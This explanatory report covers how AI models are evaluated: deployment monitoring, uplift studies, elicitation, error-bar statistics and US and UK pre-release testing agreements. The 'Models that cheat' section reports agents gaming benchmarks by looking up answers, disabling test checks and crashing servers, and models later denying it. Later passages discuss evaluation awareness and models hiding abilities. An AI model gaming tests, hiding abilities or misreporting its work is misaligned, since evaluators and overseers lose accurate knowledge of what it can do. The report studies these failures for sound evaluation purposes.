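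Monitoring continues the measurement after release, when users do things that no tester thought of. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), drew on three workshops and 87 papers to distinguish six subjects for monitoring:

- whether the system still works as intended
- whether the service stays available
- how people interact with it
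- whether it resists attack and misuse
- whether it complies with the rules
- what wider effects it has

Their report mostly lists problems. Participants said they had no standards to monitor against and often did not know what to measure. Detailed logs can expose users' private information, and employers can't see what their staff do with chatbots on personal accounts. Monitoring works best for faults that develop gradually and that the operator can correct. It is a poor substitute for earlier testing if the first serious misuse could be a disaster, or if the developer has released the model for download and can't take it back.

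An uplift study is the right choice when the question is how much a model changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which uses the model, or a control group, which does without it. Both groups attempt the same task, and the researchers compare an outcome measure, such as the share of participants who succeed:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

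Random assignment removes a problem that affects studies of voluntary standards, where those who choose to adopt a standard might have done better anyway. Randomized studies are slow and expensive compared with benchmarks, and the practice is still young. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties and found them developing shared libraries of tasks so that each team need not start from scratch. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft of guidance, SP 2400-801, on 24 November, with comments due by 22 February 2027.

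### Choosing the tasks

Many benchmarks are already public, and evaluators can usually start with one of those. The network recommends reading individual questions where possible, instead of relying on the benchmark's description, and checking how varied and difficult they are. A benchmark that every model fails or every model passes is useless for comparing them. It also helps to have a human score for comparison, since without one it may be impossible to tell whether a score of 10% is strong or weak.

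Contamination is hard to see in a single score, because memorised answers look the same as reasoned ones. Evaluators can check for it by writing new questions of equal difficulty. Suppose a model gets 90% on the public questions and 70% on the new ones, while human experts get 75% on both. The experts' results suggest that the new questions aren't harder, so the model has probably seen some of the old ones.

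A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. Three models with scores of 97%, 98% and 98% may differ greatly in ability, and their few remaining errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports wrong answers in the answer key of τ-bench, a simulated customer service test, which made some agents look overconfident when they were right. Saturation is particularly misleading in security work, where scores that stay near 100% can make a dangerous ability look as though it has stopped growing when the test has no questions hard enough to measure further growth.

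### Tools, attempts and budget

A model's score depends heavily on how evaluators word the prompt, whether the model can search the internet or run code, how long it may reason and how many attempts it gets. Adjusting these settings to bring out an ability is called elicitation. Whether every model should have the same settings depends on the evaluation's purpose. The network advises using the same scoring for all models, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that works well for one may work poorly for another.

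The number of attempts alone can transform a result. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Both 20% and 89% correctly describe this model. The 20% figure is more relevant to a company that needs the right answer the first time, and the 89% figure to an official worried about an attacker who can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked.

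Too small a budget makes a model look weaker than it is, which is a serious mistake in a test of dangerous abilities. The transcripts, or records of what the model did, may show it running out of time halfway through a promising approach. Evaluators can also double the budget on a sample of tasks. If the score rises noticeably, the original budget was too small. The network cites British research on cyber tasks in which larger budgets led to higher success rates. Evaluators can also underestimate a model because some hosting companies run compressed versions or allow shorter inputs. An unexplained gap between the evaluators' score and the developer's is a reason to check.

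Elicitation can exaggerate ability too. If evaluators try 30 prompts and report the best score, part of the improvement will be luck. They should therefore tune the settings on one set of questions and report results on another. The network suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the total and saving the remaining 20–30% for the final test. With 200 questions, that could mean 5 for exploring, 145 for tuning and 50 for the final test. The network treats these shares as a rule of thumb, but describes mixing the sets as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

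Evaluators must also decide whether to switch off the model's safeguards. If the safeguards stay on, a refusal may hide an ability that a user could reach by rephrasing the request. Testing without them shows what the model could do for someone who got past them, but not what an ordinary customer would get. Either choice can be right as long as the report clearly states which one the evaluators made.

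### Scoring

The simplest scoring uses a fixed rule, such as whether the answer matches or the program runs. Essays and plans need judgement, so evaluators often have a second language model mark them against a rubric, a written description of what earns each score. This is fast, but the second model can be biased or inconsistent. The network recommends comparing the model's marks with those of human experts on a representative sample, and possibly using several models as markers.

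An average can also hide how a system fails. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times and succeed 70% of the time. If one always fails the same three tasks, its owner can give those to a person, but if the other fails different tasks each time, its owner never knows when to step in. The Princeton researchers found that this kind of unpredictability was common when they tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability barely improved. They urged NIST to make reliability a standard objective in AI 800-2, which focuses on capability, and to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement.

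This criticism is fair for anyone buying an AI system, but it applies less to tests for dangerous abilities, where one success in twenty may be enough to cause harm. In those tests, evaluators have more reason to look at a model's best performance than its consistency.

### Models that cheat

Agents create a further problem because the tools they need for a task may also let them avoid doing it. In late 2025 CAISI used an AI tool to search its old evaluation transcripts for cheating. NIST defines this as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluators have built it. CAISI distinguished solution contamination, where a model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended work. It found both:

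| Benchmark | What models did | Logs with a successful solution due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

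These rates are lower bounds, since the search may have missed some cases. Most are small, but even 4.8% could change a ranking. A model that would score 40% without cheating but gains 4.8 points by crashing servers would rank above a model that follows the rules and scores 43%.

Other researchers found much more cheating under different conditions. NIST describes work by Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic in which some leading models cheated in most cases on "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. Scale AI, a company that tests models, blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmarks, and performance fell by about 15%. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, according to CyberScoop. The models did not reliably admit it when asked. These figures are compatible with CAISI's because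 an impossible task leaves cheating as the only way to pass, and AISI reported attempts, whereas CAISI counted successes on ordinary tasks. But CAISI's logs came from older models, and the Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers found that more capable models generally cheated more, so CAISI's rates are probably a poor guide to how often current models cheat.

CAISI's instructions were partly to blame. On Cybench, it had not told models that they couldn't look up answers. On CVE-Bench, its rule against seeking further information was so broad that it seemed to prohibit downloading the target's source code, which human security researchers do routinely. The new rules allow this, forbid searching for ready-made attacks and count a simple crash as a failure. NIST says that CAISI now runs coding tests entirely offline and limits internet use in cyber tests to installing software and visiting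 approved sites. Because real programmers and attackers use the internet, a model tested under these restrictions may look less capable than it would be in practice.

Even clear rules need enforcement, so CAISI recommends having several AI reviewers read the transcripts and people check what they flag. CAISI's AI reviewers did better when they had the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating.

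A subtler difficulty is evaluation awareness, where a model behaves differently because something in the task suggests a test. Signs of this sometimes appear in the model's written reasoning, and evaluators should report them, but their absence doesn't prove that the model was unaware.

### Reporting, and what the network left open

A reader should be able to tell from the report exactly what the evaluators tested. The network expects evaluators to record the model's version, its host, the prompts, the settings and the code, and to keep full transcripts as well as average scores. They should also report uncertainty, for example with error bars, for which NIST AI 800-3 proposes statistical models. Publishing transcripts lets others look for mistakes but can spoil a private test by revealing the questions, so publishing a representative sample is often a sensible compromise.

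CAISI's draft also calls for qualified claims. "The model fixed 70% of 500 bugs in well-known Python projects, offline, with one attempt at each" is a much narrower claim than "the model can do the work of a junior programmer", and it lets a buyer whose software is written in another language see that the result may not apply.

The network's members reached a preliminary consensus on these practices after meeting industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft of AI 800-2. The agreement is useful because evaluators in Singapore and Canada can now follow similar procedures, but it isn't evidence that ten bodies independently arrived at the same methods. The agreement also covers only automated evaluations,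 mostly of capabilities. The July guide leaves out uplift studies, red teaming and tests of how a model is inclined to behave.

Members did not settle which practices an evaluator with little money should put first, or whether cheaper evaluations that use less computing power count as good practice. There is also no established way yet to measure evaluation awareness that a model doesn't express, and no robust method for preventing unintended refusals, where a model declines a harmless test question and receives a low score for an ability it may have. The questions about cost may matter most in practice, because following all the advice would be expensive for a small institute or company.

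### From a policy question to a test plan

Suppose officials want to know whether a new model would help novices carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. They can't ethically have volunteers attempt the real thing, so they choose a harmless procedure that requires similar skills. The plan might look like this:

| Choice | Plan |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to ask the developer for stronger safeguards before release. Officials will ask if uplift is at least 10 percentage points. |
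| Ability | How much the model raises the share of untrained people who complete the harmless procedure within two weeks. Obtaining materials is outside the study. |
| Type of test | A benchmark of laboratory questions as a first screen, then an uplift study if the model does well. |
| Participants and task | 200 adults without laboratory training, randomly divided into two groups of 100. Both have the internet and the same equipment. |
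| Tools and budget | The treatment group also has the model, with its safeguards off, its highest reasoning setting and a day's training in using it. |
| Scoring | Assessors who don't know which group a person was in check the finished product against a fixed list. |
| Report | Success rates for both groups, their uncertainty, the model's version, any broken rules and the limits of the substitute task. |

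The officials set the threshold before seeing any results, so that nobody can move it to get the answer they prefer. The benchmark comes first because it is cheap, but a good score would only justify running the larger study, because a model can know a great deal about laboratory work and still give advice that a novice misunderstands.

If 30 of 100 people in the treatment group succeed, and 18 of 100 in the control group, the estimated uplift is 12 percentage points, which exceeds the threshold. With groups this small, chance could account for much of the difference, so the officials would need the error bars before relying on the estimate.

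The study could also go wrong in a less obvious way. Suppose a quarter of the control group secretly used the model at home and benefited as much as the treatment group did. The control group's expected success rate would then be

0.75 × 18% + 0.25 × 30% = 21%

The measured uplift would fall to 9 points, and the officials would wrongly conclude that the model was below their threshold. The researchers could prevent this by supervising the sessions or, with the participants' consent, recording their screens.

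Deciding what the control group should be allowed to use is harder. The new model may provide 12 points of uplift over the internet alone, but if an older model that anyone can download already provides 10, the new one adds only 2. Measuring this difference would require a third group of 100 participants who use the older model. The officials should decide before the study begins which comparison their threshold refers to.

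## Calculating how much an evaluation score can show

The officials in the laboratory study estimated an uplift of 12 percentage points, against a threshold of 10. With only 100 people in each group, that estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, which is roughly how far it would typically fall from the true value through chance alone. Evaluators often turn the standard error into a 95% interval by going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives a range from about 0 to 24 points. The study suggests that the model helps, but doesn't show whether it helps enough to meet the threshold.

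Benchmark scores need error bars, but it is often unclear what they should describe. A score of 70% could describe performance on the questions in the test or on all questions of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates these two meanings and shows how to calculate the uncertainty of each. NIST published the paper in February as NIST AI 800-3.

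### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. It is uncertain only because the model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Evaluators could measure it almost exactly if they could run every question a million times.

Generalized accuracy is how well the model would do on the wider population of similar questions. It is uncertain even for a perfectly consistent model, because a different set of 200 questions could have been easier or harder.

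The claim determines whether accuracy on the test's own questions or generalized accuracy matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where learners only need to know the answers to those questions. But an official asking whether a model can find security flaws needs generalized accuracy, because the particular flaws in the test matter little to the official.

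The narrower claim is tempting because it will look more precise. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using AI models to rate language learners, gives an example. An index of the ratings' reliability rose from 0.93 to 0.98 when the calculation treated the three AI raters as the only ones of interest. The ratings had not changed, and the higher figure did not show how other AI models would rate the learners.

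### The two standard errors

Suppose evaluators ask a model 200 questions five times each and find that 70% of the 1,000 answers are correct. They need two quantities to calculate the error bars.

The within-question variance, W, measures how inconsistently the model answers the same question. If the model has a probability p of getting a question right, the variance of a single answer is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time, and zero for one it always gets right or always gets wrong. W is the average of this variance over all the questions. The between-question variance, B, measures how much p differs from one question to another.

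Suppose W is 0.09 and B is 0.12. Their sum is 0.21, which is the required total (0.7 × 0.3) when each answer is marked right or wrong and accuracy is 70%. Evaluators who run each question only once can estimate this total but can't estimate W and B separately.

With n questions and k runs of each, the standard errors follow from formulas that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out for language models:

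benchmark accuracy: √(W/nk) = √(0.09/1,000) ≈ 0.0095

generalized accuracy: √(B/n + W/nk) = √(0.12/200 + 0.09/1,000) ≈ 0.0263

The 95% interval is therefore about ±1.9 points (68.1% to 71.9%) for the model's accuracy on these questions, and about ±5.1 points (64.9% to 75.1%) for its accuracy on similar questions.

Rerunning the questions helps much more in estimating benchmark accuracy than in estimating generalized accuracy. With 50 runs of each question instead of five, the standard error for benchmark accuracy falls from 0.95 points to 0.3, but the standard error for generalized accuracy falls only from 2.6 to 2.5. The term B/n doesn't depend on the number of runs, so only new questions can reduce it. If the evaluators had spent their original 1,000 runs on 1,000 different questions, the standard error for generalized accuracy would have been 1.4 points. This would have taken about the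 same amount of computing, but somebody would have had to write another 800 questions.

Evaluators who don't choose between the two claims can easily get the error bar wrong. One mistake is to treat 1,000 answers to 200 questions as answers to 1,000 different questions. This gives a standard error of √(0.21/1,000), or 1.4 points, which is 45% too small for generalized accuracy. Another common method divides by the number of questions and ignores the reruns, which gives √(0.21/200), or 3.2 points. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of AI 800-3, this method is valid for generalized accuracy but less precise than it could be, and it makes the intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide.

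The formulas also assume that the questions are independent, but in many benchmarks they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong. When Miller accounted for this using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Simple formulas also fail when scores are near 0% or 100%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 100.0 ± 0.0 on a mathematics benchmark of 30 questions. The formula produces a zero whenever every answer is right, even though the model might still fail on a similar question. A model that solves only 90% of such questions would still have about a 4% chance of getting all 30 right.

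Readers also need to check what the "±" means. The same assessment lists GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, at 91.4 ± 2.0 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The 2.0 is one standard error, so the 95% interval is nearly twice as wide, but the error bars on the assessment's chart of overall capabilities are 95% intervals.

### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model scores 74% on a test of the same size, with variances about the same as the first model's. Whether the 4-point gap is meaningful depends on the claim being made and on whether both models answered the same questions.

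| Claim about the gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| On these 200 questions | 1.3 points | 3.0 | 1.4 to 6.6 |
| On similar questions, with a different set for each model | 3.7 points | 1.1 | −3.3 to 11.3 |
| On similar questions, with the same set for both models | 2.0 points | 1.95 | about 0 to 8 |

An official may conclude that the second model is better on these 200 questions. A gap of 3.0 standard errors would rarely arise by chance, so a rerun would very probably put the models in the same order. That conclusion would be enough if the questions were the actual job, such as 200 forms an agency needs to process.

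If each model answered a different set, the official can't say which is better at this kind of question, because the second model may have had an easier set. The official also can't conclude that the models are equally good, because the interval includes an 11-point lead for the second model, which could matter a great deal.

Using the same questions for both models removes much of this uncertainty, because an easy set helps both of them and largely cancels out of the difference. The last row of the table assumes that the models' chances of success on each question have a correlation, r, of 0.8, meaning that they mostly find the same questions hard. The standard error of the gap is then

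√(2B(1 − r)/n + 2W/nk) = √(0.00024 + 0.00018) ≈ 0.0205

The gap is 1.95 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. An official could reasonably say that the second model is probably better but that the evidence is borderline. A gap of 1.97 would be only slightly stronger evidence, and it wouldn't be proof either.

More runs help in this case because pairing has already removed most of the uncertainty about the choice of questions, and inconsistent answers account for much of what remains. With 50 runs of each question, the same gap would be about 2.5 standard errors. Wang found that inconsistent answers usually added more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions did, across many benchmarks and pairs of models.

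It is better to calculate what a test can show before running it. If the true gap is 4 points, a paired test with 200 questions and five runs of each will miss the conventional threshold for statistical significance about half the time. Evaluators would need about 410 questions to detect that gap 80% of the time, according to Miller's sample-size formula.

Outsiders can't calculate the paired result from two published averages, because they need to know how each model did on each question. Wang's analysis depended on other researchers sharing these per-question results, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing them routinely. Like publishing transcripts, this can expose a private test.

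Rules that compare a model with a fixed threshold have a similar problem. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ask whether a benchmark score of 24.9% could really be harmless if 25.1% is dangerous. Their paper *HiBayES*, which presents a statistical framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends criteria that use probabilities. Suppose a rule applies to models with a generalized accuracy above 67%. The first model scored 70%, but its interval extends below 67%. Without other information about the model, the chance that its generalized accuracy really exceeds 67% is about 87%. Officials could decide in advance whether to act on a probability of 80% or require 95%, depending on which mistake would be worse.

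### Mixed models

The calculations so far use only averages and variances. NIST AI 800-3 also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which describe how a model's ability and a question's difficulty together produce a right or wrong answer. A simple version is

log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − δ

where p is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 0.85 has a 70% chance on a question of difficulty 0. Its chance falls to 46% if the difficulty is 1 and rises to 86% if it is −1.

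CAISI used this equation in its GLM-5.2 assessment to combine 15 benchmarks into one measure of ability. A statistical model is "mixed" if it treats some quantities as fixed, such as the abilities of the AI models being tested, and others as random draws from a wider population, such as the difficulties of the questions. Evaluators can then estimate generalized accuracy by averaging p over the whole range of difficulties, including those of unwritten questions.

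The main benefit of mixed models is that they extract more information from the same data. Each AI model's answers help to establish how hard a question is, which helps evaluators estimate the other models' abilities. Luettgau and colleagues argue that sharing information this way keeps estimates stable even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, which is valuable when one attempt at a task can cost hundreds of dollars. According to *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a summary of AI 800-3, the NIST researchers particularly recommend mixed models for small benchmarks, for tests of many AI models, and for evaluators who want to know how difficult each question is or where the variation comes from.

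This approach requires more assumptions. The simple equation assumes that one number can describe a model's ability on every question in the test and that, given ability and difficulty, success on one question doesn't affect the chance of success on another. Evaluators typically also assume that difficulties follow a bell curve. If these assumptions are badly wrong, the intervals may be narrow and misleading. NIST points out that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, which is harder when they are implicit in a simple average.

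Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, are more sceptical. Psychologists developed many of these methods for people, whose mistakes are often close to random, whereas an AI model may fail systematically because of a question's wording or format. Jo and Wilson applied four statistical models to the answers of seven open AI models on eight tasks. Simple averages and a model of ability and difficulty mostly ranked the AI models in the same order, but the two more elaborate statistical models gave noticeably different scores for "social reasoning". In one, poor social reasoning was the only possible explanation for bad film recommendations, while the other also allowed for a lack of knowledge about the world.

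This is a good reason to publish the assumptions and try more than one statistical model, but not to go back to plain averages, which also rest on assumptions. The simple formulas are usually enough for an evaluator with 2,000 independent questions and one AI model.

### Results from 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data and on 22 leading language models' answers to three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (a test of knowledge in many languages).

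On GPQA Diamond, the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy but different intervals. For generalized accuracy, the simple average gave the widest intervals, a method that used the repeated runs properly gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. As in the constructed example, some pairs of AI models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

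The mixed model also showed that chemistry questions were harder for the AI models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels had little connection with how hard the questions were for the AI models. Perhaps different things are difficult for people and AI models, or perhaps the labels were poor. Either way, evaluators shouldn't rely on such labels to choose a "hard" subset.

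Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show why it is useful to separate B from W. A set of the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic problems, the models were more consistent when they repeated a table problem, but their success varied more from one table problem to another. An evaluator with money left over would therefore gain more from writing new table problems and from rerunning the existing logic problems, but couldn't tell this from the average scores.

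### Errors outside the error bar

All these intervals describe chance variation under the test's conditions but don't include the effects of the conditions themselves. For its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt from the developer, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. The standard errors for those tests were between 0.8 and 1.4 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40–60% too small. Evaluators can reduce this problem by varying the prompts and including that variation in the calculation, but other errors are harder to include.

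One problem is choosing the wrong tasks. Generalized accuracy applies only to questions like those in the benchmark, and GPQA Diamond includes only questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The choice of benchmarks can also affect comparisons between countries. CAISI estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models, but the gap appeared to be about two months on the benchmarks its developer had chosen. Even the right tasks may not measure everything a buyer needs to know. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) argues that accuracy, however carefully measured, doesn't show whether an organisation will be able to catch an agent's mistakes.

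Contaminated data can put the whole interval in the wrong place. Suppose 40 of the 200 questions in the example had leaked into the model's training data, and the model got all of them right but only 62.5% of the other 160. Its overall score would be

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 62.5% = 70%

The evaluators would still report a generalized accuracy of 64.9% to 75.1%, which excludes the true figure of 62.5%. Their benchmark accuracy would be correct, since the model does get 70% of these questions right. Running the test another 50 times would make them more confident in a wrong estimate of its accuracy on new questions.

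The same is true if a model behaves differently when it is tested. A model that recognises the evaluation and hides an ability may do so on every run, and its consistent scores would give a small W. Evaluators could add a term for this behaviour to a mixed model, but to estimate it they would need some runs where they knew the AI model wasn't hiding the ability.

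## Testing frontier models with their developers before release

The officials in the uplift study needed access to a new model, with its safeguards off, before the public could use it, and only the developer could give it to them. Pre-deployment evaluations provide this access by having a government body test a model before its public release, with the developer's consent. In the United States, NIST's testing centre does this under voluntary agreements with companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

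### What the companies agreed to

The US AI Safety Institute announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST linked them to President Biden's executive order on AI and to voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to the administration. The agreements outlasted the order, but as MeriTalk reported, CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST does not appear to have announced any with other developers since.

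NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines an arrangement in which a developer gives CAISI access to a model before release. CAISI tests the abilities that matter for national security, and it may examine the model again after release or do research with the company.

Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which testers can compare with the version meant for customers. If the unguarded version completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks and the customer version completes 6, the first figure shows what an attacker could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards. The second shows how well the safeguards hold, and the company can study the six tasks they failed to block.

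CAISI shares its findings with the company, which decides what to do about them. NIST describes no requirement for the company to fix a problem or delay a launch.

CAISI convenes TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency taskforce on national security testing. Its experts regularly give feedback, and evaluators from across the government may join the tests. This helps most when the relevant knowledge is secret. For example, a CAISI evaluator can see that a model answers a question about nuclear weapons fluently, but someone with a security clearance may be needed to judge whether the answer is right. The agreements therefore also allow testing in classified environments.

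### How much the public learns

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on leading models that had not yet been released. NIST's total seems to include tests done after release, so the number of pre-deployment evaluations is unclear.

The public has seen very few reports on pre-deployment tests. In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute published reports on two tests it had done with its British counterpart, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. Since then, NIST's list of CAISI news has included five assessments of particular developers' models, all of Chinese models.

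Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report on an unreleased model could expose trade secrets and a detailed account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. Both reasons weaken once the model is on sale and the developer has fixed the flaw.

Politics may also have played a part. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported, relying on a Wall Street Journal story with unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented a new executive order. CAISI was to continue testing internally. It has since published assessments of three Chinese models, so any pause was only partial, but there is no sign of a similar report on an American model.

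### Joint tests with Britain

The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test advanced models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Their 2024 tests relied on the developers' cooperation. In July 2026, by contrast, they jointly tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had already released as a service. They published their results on 23 July, a week after that release and four days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model.

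The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous leader among downloadable models. It never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

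The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models in earlier tests completed it in six and seven of ten.

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone first gave it access. They also noted that the simulation was easier than a real attack: nobody defended the network, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and the designers had made sure that an attack route existed.

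Ten attempts are also too few to establish a success rate. A model with a true success rate of 30% has about a 15% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts.

The evaluators also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. An ordinary user of an American model would meet some resistance, so the gap in what users can do may be smaller than the gap in ability.

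### Agreements with a buyer and a non-profit

CAISI has signed two other agreements that do not involve access to one company's new model. The first is a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government. NIST says the memorandum will support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a GSA platform that gives agencies access to AI models. Unlike CAISI, a buyer can decline to purchase a model that does badly.

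The second is a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing data or models without their owners having to hand them over. This could make outside testing easier, because developers don't want to give away their models and evaluators don't want to reveal test questions that might end up in the next model's training data. If both can keep their material private during a test, more companies may agree to take part.

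### The order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the administration began to work out a more formal process. The result was Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave three departments (Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense, which the order calls the Department of War) 60 days to design the following procedure:

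1. Officials develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
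4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the partners get access, though news reports often describe them as ending at the public release. If a developer planned to give a covered model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and the public might not get it until November.

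NIST has a minor role. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, is one of several officials the three departments must consult when designing the benchmarks and the framework. The order does not name NIST among those the NSA director consults on whether a particular model is covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) highlighted the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the White House added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted only after a draft in May. It also cut the access period from 90 days to 30, although some in industry had wanted 14.

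There is a case for giving this job to the NSA because it knows more than NIST about how states attack computer systems. Secret benchmarks are also harder for developers to train on. But the benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so the order provides no equivalent process for biological or chemical risks, which CAISI tests under its own agreements. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

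### A framework that few people have read

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a wider group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

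The administration did not publish the framework, although the order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that just because the framework was unclassified did not mean the government would broadcast it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

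Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people familiar with the August meetings, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to the release version as possible.

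Test results from an early version of a model may not apply to the product that customers receive, because developers keep training the model and adjusting its safeguards. Testing a nearly finished model gives more relevant results, but the developer then has less time to act on them and more to lose from a delay.

The framework leaves out open models, even though testing them before release would be especially valuable because developers can't withdraw them afterward. A voluntary American process would not have covered Kimi K3 in any case.

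It is also unclear who qualifies as a trusted partner. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). This matters for Britain because its institute has relied on shared access for joint tests.

The secrecy also has commercial effects. A company that has read the framework can plan its launches around a government review, while a smaller rival that hasn't must guess whether the review will apply to it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) made this argument in September, when a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release it "baffling".

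On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate agreement about their own conduct, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, hire independent auditors and have a board-level committee review progress (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The White House announced no means of enforcement, and President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

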